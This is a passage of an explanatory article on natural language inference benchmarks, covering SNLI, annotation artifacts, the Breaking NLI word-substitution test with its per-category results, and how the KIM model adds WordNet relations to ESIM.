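# Word-substitution and word-overlap tests of natural language inference models, and the effect of external lexical knowledge

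## The task, the data and the models under test

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether one sentence, the hypothesis, follows from another, the premise. A system receives both sentences and labels the pair as entailment, contradiction or neutral. If the premise "Two dogs are running through a field" is true, then "There are animals outdoors" must also be true, so the label is entailment. "The pets are sitting on a couch" cannot be true of the same dogs at the same moment, so the label is contradiction. "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" may or may not be true, so the label is neutral.

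Researchers adopted NLI, first called recognizing textual entailment (RTE), as a test of language understanding because doing it well requires little besides understanding the two sentences. By 2018 the best systems came within a few percentage points of human accuracy on the standard test. From that year on, several groups wrote much simpler sentence pairs, many differing by a single word, and the same systems got a large share of them wrong. How to interpret those failures depends a good deal on where the training data came from and how the systems compare words.

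### SNLI and MultiNLI

The dog sentences come from the instructions for the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), which Bowman, Angeli and colleagues introduced in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (2015). The RTE datasets of the time held fewer than a thousand examples each, too few to train a neural network. Bowman and colleagues hired about 2,500 people through Amazon's crowdwork site Mechanical Turk. Each worker read the caption of a photo, without seeing the photo, and wrote three new captions: one definitely true, one that might be true and one definitely false. The original caption served as the premise and the new ones as hypotheses. This produced 570,152 pairs, all but 20,000 of them for training. About a tenth of the pairs were each labelled by four more workers, and for 98% of these at least three of the five labels, counting the caption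 writer's, agreed.

Photo captions describe concrete scenes, so SNLI has few examples involving time, belief or possibility. Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017) introduced MultiNLI in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* to cover these subjects. They collected its 433,000 pairs in much the same way as SNLI's, but took the premises from ten kinds of American English, including fiction, government reports, travel guides and telephone calls. Only five of the ten appear in the training data. The "matched" half of the test set covers those five, and the "mismatched" half covers the rest. MultiNLI is harder than SNLI. ESIM, one of the models described below, scored 86.7% on SNLI when trained on SNLI, but about 72% on MultiNLI when trained on MultiNLI. When trained on MultiNLI and tested on SNLI, it scored 60.7%, so what it learned from one dataset transferred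 only partly to the other.

Williams and colleagues found that only 1.6% of hypotheses in SNLI and 1.2% in MultiNLI differ from their premise by one added, replaced or moved word. But when Bowman (2016), in *The Stanford NLI Corpus Revisited*, tagged 100 SNLI test pairs by hand, 28 of them contained two words, one in each sentence, that entailed or contradicted each other. Most SNLI pairs with such words also differ in other ways, though, and a model can use those differences instead.

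### One event, two sentences

Whether two sentences contradict each other depends on whether they are assumed to describe the same event. Bowman and colleagues give the example of two sentences that differ only in whether a boat sank in the Pacific or the Atlantic. The pair is a contradiction if both sentences report the same sinking, but neutral if there may have been two boats. Either assumption causes problems. If the sentences can describe different events, hardly anything short of a sweeping universal claim could contradict another sentence. But assuming a single event makes "Ruth Bader Ginsburg was appointed to the US Supreme Court" contradict "I had a sandwich for lunch today," since no event is both an appointment and a lunch.

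Bowman and colleagues chose the same-event reading and relied on the captions to make it feel natural. A worker who reads that a dog is lying in the grass can assume the dog is the main subject of the photo and write a false caption about it. Williams and colleagues expected this approach to fail on more abstract text and were surprised that it did not. Individual workers matched the majority label 88.7% of the time on MultiNLI, compared with 89.0% on SNLI.

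Glockner, Shwartz and Goldberg (2018), in *Breaking NLI Systems with Sentences that Require Simple Lexical Inferences*, label the pair "The man is holding a saxophone" and "The man is holding an electric guitar" a contradiction, although a man could hold both. The label follows from SNLI's convention that both sentences describe the same event. A footnote explains that, under SNLI's rules, the premise names the most prominent thing in the scene, so it cannot be describing a man with two instruments. The older RTE datasets did not assume a shared event, so by their standards "The president visited Alabama" and "The president visited Mississippi" would be neutral.

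Models learn this convention and apply it where it does not hold. In *On Reference (In-)Determinacy in Natural Language Inference*, Chen, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) paired factual claims with sentences from Wikipedia, most of them irrelevant to the claim. A language model trained on SNLI alone found 94% of the real contradictions, but only about 8% of the pairs it labelled as contradictions were real ones. The pairs came from cases where another NLI model had predicted entailment or contradiction, so the error rate on ordinary text is probably lower. The result still matters for the saxophone pair, because a model that answers "neutral" there has departed from SNLI's convention but may have interpreted both words correctly.

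### How the models compare words

The neural models in the first word-substitution tests all start from word embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers, typically 300, that represents one word. These models used GloVe embeddings, which are derived from the words that tend to occur near each word in a huge body of text, so words that appear in similar contexts get similar numbers. But "happy" appears in contexts much like those of both "joyful" and "sad," and "Mexico" appears in contexts much like those of "Peru." Similar embeddings therefore indicate that two words are related, but not whether they agree in meaning or exclude each other.

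The simplest way to combine words into sentences is with a sentence encoder, which turns the premise and the hypothesis into separate vectors, each computed without reference to the other sentence. A small classifier then compares the two vectors, so it has no separate representation of a word such as "saxophone", only a summary of the whole sentence. Many encoders use a bidirectional LSTM, a recurrent network that processes the sentence word by word from both ends and updates a running memory at each step.

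Attention between sentences brings the comparison down to the level of words. Parikh, Täckström and colleagues (2016), in *A Decomposable Attention Model for Natural Language Inference*, argued that matching up small pieces of the two sentences is often enough. Given a premise in which thunder and lightning keep Bob from sleeping, a reader can accept "Bob is awake" by matching "cannot sleep" with "awake," and reject "It is sunny outside" by matching the storm with "sunny." Their Decomposable Attention model does this in three steps. With $a_i$ for the embedding of the $i$-th premise word and $b_j$ for that of the $j$-th hypothesis word, it first scores every pair of words and uses the scores to build, for each premise word, a weighted mix of the hypothesis words that match it best:

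$$e_{ij} = F(a_i)^\top F(b_j), \qquad \beta_i = \sum_j \frac{\exp(e_{ij})}{\sum_k \exp(e_{ik})}\, b_j$$

Here $F$ is a small neural network. A second network then compares each $a_i$ with its counterpart $\beta_i$, and the model does the same in the other direction, from hypothesis to premise. It adds up the results of these comparisons, and a classifier picks the label. The basic version ignores word order and keeps the embeddings fixed during training. It reached 86.3% on SNLI with about 380,000 parameters, far fewer than competing models used.

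ESIM, the Enhanced Sequential Inference Model of Chen, Ling and colleagues (2016), in *Enhanced LSTM for Natural Language Inference*, puts word order back in. A bidirectional LSTM reads each sentence first, so that the vector for a word also reflects its surroundings. ESIM then aligns the two sentences with the same weighting formula. For each premise word, with vector $\bar a_i$ and aligned counterpart $\tilde a_i$, it joins four things together:

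$$m_i = [\,\bar a_i;\ \tilde a_i;\ \bar a_i - \tilde a_i;\ \bar a_i \odot \tilde a_i\,]$$

The last two are the difference and the element-by-element product, which Chen and colleagues included hoping to capture relations such as contradiction. A second LSTM processes these comparisons in order, and a classifier uses the averages and maxima of its outputs. ESIM scored 88.0% on SNLI. Unlike Decomposable Attention, it updates its word embeddings during training, so with enough examples it can in principle learn to move the embeddings of "happy" and "sad" further apart.

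In the saxophone pair, nearly every word aligns with a copy of itself, and comparing those words yields almost no difference. The label therefore depends on how the network has learned to treat the difference between "saxophone" and "electric guitar." Parikh and colleagues had already found this problem in 2016. Their model and the two others they examined all judged that "A woman closes her eyes as she plays her cello" entails "The woman has her eyes open." They described this as typical of a group of errors in which the sentences differ by one critical word and the models miss it.

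### What a good score can hide

Errors of that kind lowered the overall scores only slightly, partly because of how the crowdworkers wrote the hypotheses. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained an off-the-shelf text classifier on the hypotheses alone. It labelled 67.0% of the SNLI test set correctly, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most frequent label. On the two halves of MultiNLI it scored 53.9% and 52.3%, compared with about 35% for the same baseline. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, independently got similar results with a sentence encoder, which scored 69.0% on SNLI and about 55% on MultiNLI's development data. Their hypothesis-only model beat the most-frequent-label baseline on six of the ten datasets they tried.

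The cues make sense as the habits of people writing hundreds of captions. To write a true sentence, workers generalized, so "animal," "instrument" and "outdoors" point to entailment. To write one that might be true, they added a reason or a purpose. To write a false one, they used "nobody" or "no," or described everyone as asleep, which rules out almost any other activity. The instructions may have contributed to some of these habits, because the sample answers about the two dogs contain "animals," "outdoors" and a purpose clause. Length is also a cue, as neutral hypotheses tend to be long and entailed ones short. Gururangan and colleagues also found that 8.8% of SNLI's entailed hypotheses use only words from their premise, against 0.2% of the others. Training on such data therefore encourages a model to treat shared words as a sign of entailment.

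To test whether full models also used these cues, Gururangan and colleagues divided the SNLI test set into "Easy" pairs, which their hypothesis-only classifier got right, and "Hard" pairs, which it got wrong. ESIM scored 92.6% on the Easy pairs and 71.3% on the Hard ones; Decomposable Attention scored 92.4% and 69.4%. Both did far better than guessing on the Hard pairs, so they did not rely on cues alone. The gap between the Easy and Hard scores is not a clean measure of how much they relied on cues, because Easy pairs also contain real inferences. For example, a model may correctly label a pair that goes from "dog" to "animal" because it has learned that a dog is an animal, or only because it has learned which label usually goes with the word "animal".

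Such patterns appear in pairs written by language models as well as by crowdworkers. According to *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025), a hypothesis-only classifier trained on SNLI scored 72% on SNLI pairs and 88% on pairs written by OpenAI's GPT-4. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) still lists "not," "nobody," "no" and "never" as the leading cues for contradiction.

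### Word relations

Linguists have names for the facts that a model needs in the saxophone pair, and WordNet records many of them. WordNet is a database of English words that the psychologist George Miller and his colleagues at Princeton began to build by hand in 1985. It groups words into sets of synonyms and links the sets to one another. The relations that matter here, with the label that each usually produces when one word of the premise gives way to another, are these:

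| The new word is ... | Meaning | Example (premise word → new word) | Usual label |
|---|---|---|---|
| a synonym | same or nearly the same meaning | sad → unhappy | entailment |
| a hypernym | a broader term | champagne → wine | entailment |
| a hyponym | a narrower term | wine → champagne | neutral |
| an antonym | an opposite | sitting → standing | contradiction |
| a co-hyponym | another word under the same broader term | saxophone → electric guitar | contradiction |

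The labels in the last column usually hold, but there are exceptions. Negation swaps the labels in the second and third rows, since a couple who drink no wine drink no champagne either. Co-hyponyms do not always exclude each other. Singers and dancers are both kinds of performer, for example, but one person can be a singer and a dancer. The label in the saxophone row depends on the same-event assumption.

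RTE systems before the neural era routinely looked such relations up. In Bowman and colleagues' trials, a conventional classifier that only had to tell entailment from everything else improved from 72.2% to 75.0% on SNLI when they added WordNet, a similar resource for verbs and some features of sentence structure. The neural models scored higher without using these lexical resources. The exception was KIM, a version of ESIM with WordNet relations built in, which scored only 0.6 points higher than ESIM on SNLI. The gain could be small because KIM made poor use of WordNet, or because the SNLI test set rarely requires it.

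### Challenge sets

Deciding between the two takes a test that isolates word knowledge. A challenge set is a test set that researchers build to test one ability or expose one weakness, and use alongside the ordinary test. Isabelle and Cherry (2017), in *A Challenge Set Approach to Evaluating Machine Translation*, wrote one by hand, with each sentence aimed at a particular difference between English and French. The survey *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* (2018) traces the idea to test suites of the 1990s, including a 1996 suite on meaning that covered quantifiers, plurals and ellipsis, and describes a gap of about two decades before interest returned. Because a challenge set is not typical of ordinary text, a score on one does not measure how often a model will go wrong on such text.

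The NLI tests were modelled directly on work in reading comprehension, where a system answers questions about a paragraph. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, added one misleading sentence to the end of each paragraph. One question asked which quarterback was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII, and the correct answer was John Elway. After they added a sentence about a quarterback named Jeff Dean in "Champ Bowl XXXIV," a leading system answered Jeff Dean. A program generated such sentences by altering the question, replacing nouns and adjectives with WordNet antonyms, and names and numbers with close neighbours in GloVe. It then added a false answer, and crowdworkers corrected the grammar. Across sixteen published systems, the average F1 score, which measures word overlap between a system's answer and the correct one, fell from 75% to 36%. Human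 scores fell from 92.6% to 79.5%, but only to 89.2% when Jia and Liang picked the added sentence at random instead of searching for the one that lowered the score most.

Jia and Liang found that reading systems kept treating a sentence as relevant after an edit had changed what it was about. They called this weakness overstability, the reverse of the known tendency of image classifiers to change their answer after edits too small for a person to notice. Glockner and colleagues say this work inspired theirs. Instead of adding a sentence, they changed one word or short phrase of an SNLI premise and used the result as the hypothesis.

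## How single-word substitutions exposed failures in SNLI-trained models

Breaking NLI contains 8,193 sentence pairs, each made by replacing a single word in a premise. Glockner and colleagues built it to test whether a model trained on SNLI learns relations between words, such as synonymy and opposition, from its training pairs alone. They therefore took the premises from the SNLI training set and used only replacement words that occur in it.

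### Building the pairs

Glockner and colleagues took the replacement words from websites for people learning English, sorted them into topics such as colors, drinks, rooms and countries, and added antonyms from WordNet. They wanted words that exclude each other but fit the same sentence, so they kept a WordNet antonym only if it was the same part of speech as the original word and the two had sufficiently similar GloVe embeddings. For countries and nationalities, they chose pairs that are close geographically, such as Japan and China, or culturally, such as Argentina and Spain. As a side effect, the test contains many pairs with similar embeddings, which should be the hardest for a model that gets its word knowledge from embeddings.

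Every replacement word occurs in the SNLI training set and has a pretrained embedding, so unseen words cannot explain a model's errors. Some are still rare, however. "Portugal" occurs in one training example and "man" in 248,051, and the median is about 150 examples per word.

Glockner and colleagues next found SNLI premises that contained a listed word and wrote several hypotheses for each by replacing that word with related ones. They intended synonyms and hypernyms to produce entailment, and antonyms and mutually exclusive co-hyponyms to produce contradiction. Neutral pairs were only a by-product. When a phrase such as "electric guitar" replaced a single word, they adjusted the article or preposition to fit.

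Automatic replacement can produce nonsense, for example when "Syria" replaces "Jordan" in a sentence about Michael Jordan. To catch such cases, a filter dropped any sentence in which the replacement created a two-word sequence that occurred fewer than ten times in Wikipedia. It checked only neighbouring words, so some strange sentences passed. In one, protesters' signs that read "stop killing in Iran" in the premise read "go killing in Iran" in the hypothesis. In another, a boy in second grade became a boy in "16th grade."

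### From three votes to a label

Three Mechanical Turk workers then judged each pair. All had passed a qualification test and had an approval rate of at least 99% on 1,000 or more earlier tasks. Glockner and colleagues told them to treat the two sentences as describing the same event, as in SNLI, but did not ask them to choose a label. Each worker answered three yes/no questions:

1. Do both sentences describe the same event?
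2. Does the hypothesis add information that the premise lacks?
3. Is the hypothesis ungrammatical or otherwise incorrect?

If any worker answered yes to the last question, the pair was discarded. For the remaining pairs, a no to the first question counted as a vote for contradiction, while a yes counted as a vote for neutral if the hypothesis added information and for entailment if it did not. The majority of the three votes became the gold label, which counts as correct in scoring.

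For example, "kitchen" is on the list of rooms, so the premise "The children are in the kitchen" was paired with the hypothesis "The children are in the bedroom." This hypothesis passed the Wikipedia filter, and no worker objected to its grammar. The gold label is contradiction, and the copy of the data on the dataset-hosting site Hugging Face lists two votes for contradiction and one for neutral. Under the rules above, the third worker must have thought that the sentences could describe the same event and that the second added something to the first. All three workers voted for contradiction when the hypothesis put the children in a prison cell, a courtroom, a garage or a classroom.

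The workers also disagreed about numbers. For "The two people are crawling towards the cows," one of the three voted neutral each time "two" was replaced with a larger number, perhaps because if eleven people are crawling, then two are. The questions allow this kind of disagreement. A worker who answers no to the first one may mean that the sentences cannot both be true, or only that they seem to be about different scenes, and a no counts towards contradiction in either case.

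One premise can yield different labels depending on the word substituted. In Hugging Face's *Zero-Shot Classification* collection, a premise about a man with a saxophone is paired with five hypotheses. Replacing the saxophone with a French horn, a piano, an electric guitar, or an acoustic guitar produces a contradiction, but "The man is holding an instrument" is an entailment.

The final set has 7,164 contradictions, 982 entailments and 47 neutral pairs. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement among the workers, was 0.61, compared with 0.67 for SNLI. Kappa is 0 when workers agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. About 87% of the new pairs are contradictions, so workers would often agree by chance, and kappa discounts that agreement. The lower kappa therefore does not mean that the new pairs were harder to judge. A rough calculation from the label counts suggests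 that two workers gave the same label about 90% of the time, compared with just under 80% for SNLI.

Glockner and colleagues estimated human accuracy at 94.1% on the new test and 87.7% on SNLI, so the new test is easier for people. Their estimation method is poorly documented. In *Breaking NLI*, the notes released with the data, Glockner, Shwartz and Goldberg (2018) explain that they adapted the method from another paper and that only an earlier version of that paper describes it.

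### Scores without external knowledge

Glockner and colleagues tested three models that get their word knowledge only from GloVe and the training pairs: ESIM, Decomposable Attention and the Residual-Stacked-Encoder of Nie and Bansal (2017). They used a reimplementation of Decomposable Attention that was slightly weaker than the original. The Residual-Stacked-Encoder is a sentence encoder without attention between the sentences. It stacks several bidirectional LSTMs, and each layer receives the word embeddings along with the summed outputs of the layers below. Like ESIM, it updates its embeddings during training.

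Each model was trained on SNLI alone, on SNLI plus MultiNLI, and on SNLI plus SciTail, a set of 27,026 pairs drawn from science exams. The extra data might contain word knowledge that SNLI's photo captions lack.

| Model | Training data | SNLI test | Breaking NLI | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposable Attention | SNLI | 84.7% | 51.9% | 32.8 |
| | SNLI + MultiNLI | 84.9% | 65.8% | 19.1 |
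| | SNLI + SciTail | 85.0% | 49.0% | 36.0 |
| ESIM | SNLI | 87.9% | 65.6% | 22.3 |
| | SNLI + MultiNLI | 86.3% | 74.9% | 11.4 |
| | SNLI + SciTail | 88.3% | 67.7% | 20.6 |
| Residual-Stacked-Encoder | SNLI | 86.0% | 62.2% | 23.8 |
| | SNLI + MultiNLI | 84.6% | 68.2% | 16.4 |
| | SNLI + SciTail | 85.0% | 60.1% | 24.9 |

With SNLI as the only training data, every model lost more than 20 points on the new pairs. ESIM had matched the human estimate on SNLI but scored 28.5 points below it on Breaking NLI. The gap between the best and worst models was also much wider, at 13.7 points compared with 3.2 on SNLI. Software can classify most of the new pairs correctly, since KIM and a simple WordNet lookup both scored above 80%.

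Adding MultiNLI to the training data improved all three models' scores on Breaking NLI, although it slightly lowered two of the models' SNLI scores. Glockner and colleagues attribute the improvement to the near doubling of the training data. Decomposable Attention gained the most, 13.9 points. Because its embeddings stay fixed during training, the gain must come from the small networks that compare the words. ESIM trained on both datasets still got a quarter of the Breaking NLI pairs wrong.

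SciTail made little difference, raising ESIM's score by about two points and lowering the other two models' scores by two or three. Glockner and colleagues suspect that it is too unlike the other datasets. It is about a twentieth the size of SNLI, and its pairs are labeled only entailment or neutral, so it has no examples of words that contradict each other. These two differences would be enough to explain the result.

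### Which words the models got wrong

The overall scores hide large differences between categories. The scores below are for models trained on SNLI alone. Contradiction is the main label in every category except synonyms.

| Category | Example | Pairs | Decomposable Attention | ESIM | Residual-Stacked-Encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonyms | loves → dislikes | 1,147 | 41.6% | 70.4% | 58.2% |
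| Antonyms from WordNet | sitting → standing | 706 | 55.1% | 74.6% | 67.9% |
| Cardinal numbers | five → seven | 759 | 53.5% | 75.5% | 53.1% |
| Ordinal numbers | fifth → 16th | 663 | 2.1% | 21.0% | 5.4% |
| Nationalities | Greek → Italian | 755 | 37.5% | 35.9% | 70.9% |
| Countries | Mexico → Peru | 613 | 15.2% | 25.4% | 66.2% |
| Drinks | lemonade → beer | 731 | 52.9% | 63.7% | 52.0% |
| Colors | red → blue | 699 | 85.0% | 96.1% | 87.0% |
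| Rooms | kitchen → bathroom | 595 | 59.2% | 69.4% | 63.4% |
| Materials | stone → glass | 397 | 65.2% | 89.7% | 79.9% |
| Vegetables | tomato → potato | 109 | 43.1% | 31.2% | 37.6% |
| Instruments | harmonica → harp | 65 | 96.9% | 90.8% | 96.9% |
| Planets | Mars → Venus | 60 | 31.7% | 3.3% | 21.7% |
| Synonyms | happy → joyful | 894 | 97.5% | 99.7% | 86.1% |

Captions often mention colors but rarely mention planets, and ESIM was far more accurate on colors. It correctly labelled 96.1% of the color pairs, such as "red" and "blue", but only two of the 60 planet pairs, such as "Mars" and "Venus". The model had evidently learned about particular categories or words rather than a general rule that different members of a category exclude each other.

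Ordinals, nationalities and countries make up a quarter of the test but account for more than half of ESIM's errors. Without them, ESIM would have scored about 78% instead of 65.6%. The size of the drop therefore depends partly on how many pairs Glockner and colleagues generated for each category, and the 65.6% is not an estimate of how accurately ESIM handles word relations in general.

The three models also differ in which words they fail on. The Residual-Stacked-Encoder labelled 66.2% of the country pairs correctly, far more than either attention model, but it did almost as badly as Decomposable Attention on ordinals. Attention models compare aligned words directly, so they may treat two countries with nearly the same embedding as the same word. That would explain the difference on countries, but not why the encoder fails on ordinals.

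### Pairs with similar embeddings

Glockner and colleagues suspected that the models did badly on ordinals, nationalities and countries because the words in each of these groups have similar embeddings. They measured this with cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors $u$ and $v$:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert\, \lVert v \rVert}$$

The value is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For Decomposable Attention, accuracy on contradicting pairs fell steadily as the similarity of the two words rose:

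| Cosine similarity of the two words | Pairs labelled correctly |
|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 46.2% |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 42.3% |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 37.5% |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 29.7% |
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 20.2% |

The analysis leaves out multi-word replacements. In one example from Glockner and colleagues' conference slides, "A man starts his day in India" becomes "A man starts his day in Malaysia."

The design of Decomposable Attention makes this pattern likely. If the model aligns "India" mostly with "Malaysia," and the two words have nearly the same embedding, its comparison network receives almost the same input as it would if "India" were matched with itself. The network can then hardly produce a different output, and the model cannot move the two embeddings apart.

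This closeness is expected because embeddings reflect the contexts that words appear in. *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints* (2016) found that GloVe placed "cheaper" and "inexpensive" close to "expensive." According to *Using Distributional Thesaurus Embedding for Co-hyponymy Detection* (2020), co-hyponyms also tend to be closer to each other than to their hypernyms, so "owl" is nearer to "crow" and "vulture" than to "animal." *A Hybrid Protocol for Large-Scale Semantic Dataset Generation in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) still treats separating antonyms from synonyms as a core difficulty for methods of this kind.

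Similarity explains only part of the failure, though. Even in the least similar group, Decomposable Attention got fewer than half of the pairs right. Color words appear in near-identical contexts, yet the model scored 85.0% on them. So it can learn to distinguish such words, at least when they are common enough in the training data.

### Pairs seen in training

ESIM gives a better view of what training can do, because it adjusts its embeddings. Glockner and colleagues counted, for each pair of words in the test, how many SNLI training contradictions had the original word in the premise and the replacement in the hypothesis. ESIM's accuracy rose sharply with that count:

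| Training contradictions with the word pair | 0 | 1–4 | 5–9 | 10–49 | 50–99 | 100+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESIM's accuracy | 40.2% | 70.6% | 91.4% | 92.1% | 97.5% | 98.5% |

Pairs such as "man" and "woman" often occur on opposite sides of a contradiction. About five examples seem to be enough for ESIM to learn most pairs. Glockner and colleagues conclude that ESIM can learn word knowledge this way, but very inefficiently, since no dataset will contain examples of every pair of mutually exclusive words.

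The figures show only a correlation, and words that often occur together in contradictions also tend to be common overall, so some of the rise may come from better knowledge of each word separately. The counts also include training pairs that contain both words but contradict for some other reason. It is also unclear from the figures whether ESIM learned that two words exclude each other, or only that examples with one word in the premise and the other in the hypothesis are usually labeled contradiction.

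Sanchez Carmona, Mitchell and Riedel (2018), in *Behavior Analysis of NLI Models*, took contradictions from the SNLI training set that contained an antonym pair and swapped the two words between premise and hypothesis. In one example, the premise describes a soccer game at sunset and the hypothesis describes a basketball game at sunrise. After the swap, the soccer game is at sunrise and the basketball game is at sunset. The correct label is still contradiction, because sunset and sunrise exclude each other in either order. They tested ESIM, Decomposable Attention and a simpler encoder.

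The two attention models, ESIM and Decomposable Attention, often failed to recognize antonyms as contradictions when the training data contained them only in the opposite order. Across all the swapped pairs, ESIM's accuracy fell only from 97.0% to 93.3%, and Decomposable Attention's stayed at 94.6%, but most of those pairs also occur in the swapped order somewhere in the training data. On the 40 that do not, ESIM scored 60% and Decomposable Attention 50%. Despite the small sample, the difference from the other pairs is statistically significant for all three models. The results were almost the same when the two sentences were identical except for the antonyms, as in Breaking NLI.

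Decomposable Attention's predictions also depended on the label that each word pair most often had in training. The correct label for every swapped example was contradiction, which the model predicted for 98.5% of the examples whose word pair usually had that label in training, but for only about 81% of those whose pair was usually labelled neutral. For antonyms at least, much of what the frequency table shows is therefore memorization of particular word pairs in a particular order.

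Sanchez Carmona and colleagues got a different result when they swapped hypernym pairs such as "footbridge" and "bridge." Such a swap can change the correct label, because someone on a footbridge is on a bridge, but someone on a bridge may not be on a footbridge. They found no sign that the models did worse on word pairs in an order that never occurs in training. They think the pretrained embeddings carry some information about which of two words is broader. This limits the conclusion from Breaking NLI, which consists mostly of antonyms and co-hyponyms. Models of this kind can generalize about some word relations, but much less well about which words exclude each other.

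In the same experiments, ESIM scored 31.5%, a little below chance, when swapping a hypernym pair changed the correct label. It mostly repeated the label from before the swap. Sanchez Carmona and colleagues compare this to labelling an example by finding the most similar one in the training data. Breaking NLI also reuses training sentences, which should have made the test easy, but some of the models' errors on it may have come from the same reliance on similar training examples.

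### Synonyms and word overlap

All three models did better than the WordNet lookup on synonyms. ESIM labelled 99.7% of the synonym pairs correctly and Decomposable Attention 97.5%. Glockner and colleagues suggest that the models answered "entailment" because the two sentences share nearly all their words, so they do not take these scores as a sign that the models know synonyms.

*Looking at the Overlooked* (2022) defines word overlap as the share of the hypothesis's words that also occur in the premise:

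$$\text{overlap} = \frac{|h \cap p|}{|h|}$$

Breaking NLI includes the premise "The bubbles carry small animals to the moon." Replacing "small" with "little" gives a hypothesis that the premise entails, and replacing it with "large" gives one that contradicts the premise. In both cases, seven of the eight words match. A model that relied on overlap alone would predict entailment both times and be right only for "little". Such a model would have high accuracy on synonyms and low accuracy on mutually exclusive words.

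SNLI could easily teach a model to do this, because it contains few contradictions made by changing one word in an otherwise identical sentence. In *Evaluating Compositionality in Sentence Embeddings*, Dasgupta, Guo and colleagues (2018) ranked SNLI's sentence pairs by word overlap. Contradictions make up a third of the dataset but only 8.5% of the 1,000 pairs with the highest overlap. Antonyms also predict contradiction less well in high-overlap pairs. Across SNLI, 61.2% of the pairs whose sentences contain opposites are contradictions. Among high-overlap pairs with opposites, only 28.9% are contradictions, while 34.3% are entailments.

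Dasgupta and colleagues tested InferSent, a sentence encoder trained on SNLI, on comparisons such as "The woman is more cheerful than the man." Some hypotheses repeated the premise, and others contradicted it by swapping "the woman" and "the man." InferSent labelled most pairs of both kinds as entailment and scored 50.4%. But when the only change was from "more" to "less," it usually labelled the pair a contradiction, so a familiar pair of opposites could affect the label more than the words the sentences shared.

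Of the 1,000 SNLI pairs with the most word overlap, 50.8% are entailments and 40.7% are neutral, so high overlap is strong evidence against contradiction but much weaker evidence for entailment over neutral. *Analyzing machine-learned representations* (2019), which uses the same comparison sentences, likewise describes InferSent's tendency as a bias against the contradiction label.

Two other findings show that overlap cannot be the whole explanation. ESIM correctly labeled about 61% of the pairs outside the synonym category, nearly all of which are contradictions with high overlap. When Sanchez Carmona and colleagues put hypernym pairs into otherwise identical sentences, swapping the words changed the correct label for about 93% of the examples. A model that always answered entailment could average at most about 54% accuracy over the original and swapped versions. Decomposable Attention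 averaged 82% and ESIM 67%, so the differing word affected both models' predictions.

Similar embeddings could also produce high scores on synonyms. "Happy" and "joyful" have similar embeddings, as do "Mexico" and "Peru." A model that answers entailment whenever the differing words have similar embeddings would get the first pair right and the second wrong, without relying on word overlap. Separating the two explanations would require replacing a word with an unrelated one, which keeps overlap high but makes similarity low. Breaking NLI has no such control, and Glockner and colleagues report how often each model was right but not which wrong label it chose. Their data give good reason to doubt that the synonym scores reflect knowledge of synonyms, but do not establish that overlap produced them.

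## How KIM builds WordNet relations into a neural model

KIM, the Knowledge-based Inference Model, looks up word relations in WordNet while it compares two sentences, so it does not have to learn every pair of mutually exclusive words from SNLI. It extends ESIM, and several of the same researchers built both. Chen and colleagues ended the ESIM paper by suggesting WordNet as a resource to try next. In *Natural Language Inference with External Knowledge* (2017), Chen, Zhu and colleagues asked whether a model can learn everything it needs from its training pairs and, if not, how to supply the rest.

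Chen and colleagues' main example comes from SNLI. The premise is "An African person standing in a wheat field" and the hypothesis is "A person standing in a corn field." The correct label is contradiction, but ESIM predicted entailment. They attribute the error to a shortage of training examples that relate wheat to corn. WordNet lists both as kinds of cereal, and KIM, which had access to that fact, predicted contradiction.

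### Five numbers for each pair of words

For each premise word $i$ and hypothesis word $j$, KIM builds a vector $r_{ij}$ of five numbers between 0 and 1, one for each relation in this table:

| Relation | Value for the pair (first word, second word) | Example | Pairs in WordNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synonymy | 1 if the words share a synonym set or are identical | felicitous, good: 1 | 237,937 |
| Antonymy | 1 if the words are antonyms | wet, dry: 1 | 6,617 |
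| Hypernymy | $1 - n/8$ if the second word is a broader term | dog, canid: 0.875 | 753,086 |
| Hyponymy | $1 - n/8$ if the second word is a narrower term | canid, dog: 0.875 | 753,086 |
| Co-hyponymy | 1 if the words share a hypernym but no synonym set | dog, wolf: 1 | 3,674,700 |

Every value is 0 when the relation does not hold. The number $n$ counts the steps between the two words in WordNet's hierarchy. A canid is any member of the dog family, one step above "dog," so the value is $1 - 1/8 = 0.875$. "Carnivore" is two steps up and gets 0.75. In the order of the table, the full vectors for three of these pairs are:

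$$r(\text{dog}, \text{canid}) = (0,\ 0,\ 0.875,\ 0,\ 0)$$
$$r(\text{canid}, \text{dog}) = (0,\ 0,\ 0,\ 0.875,\ 0)$$
$$r(\text{dog}, \text{wolf}) = (0,\ 0,\ 0,\ 0,\ 1)$$

The first two differ because the order of the words matters for entailment. Every dog is a canid, for example, but not every canid is a dog.

Chen and colleagues took most of this scheme from Bill MacCartney's 2009 dissertation on NLI. They added co-hyponymy themselves and found that it improved the results significantly. It probably helped because KIM would otherwise have almost no information about which words exclude each other. Words such as "wheat" and "corn" exclude each other but are not antonyms, and WordNet has about 555 times as many co-hyponym pairs as antonym pairs.

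The vector does not specify a label. Two words with a 1 for co-hyponymy, such as "singers" and "dancers," may not make their sentences contradict each other, so KIM has to learn from the SNLI training pairs what each relation usually implies. It can learn this from "dog" and "wolf" and apply it to "wheat" and "corn" because both pairs have the same vector. *Teach the Rules, Provide the Facts* (Rozen, Amar and colleagues, 2021) describes the general idea using hypernyms. A model can learn from bananas and fruit that a word usually entails its hypernym, and then needs only to look up that a pangolin is an animal.

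### The alignment bonus

KIM reads both sentences with a bidirectional LSTM, exactly as ESIM does. WordNet first comes in when the model aligns the words. ESIM scores a pair of words by the dot product of their vectors, $\bar a_i$ and $\bar b_j$. KIM adds a bonus $\lambda$ if WordNet records any of the five relations between them:

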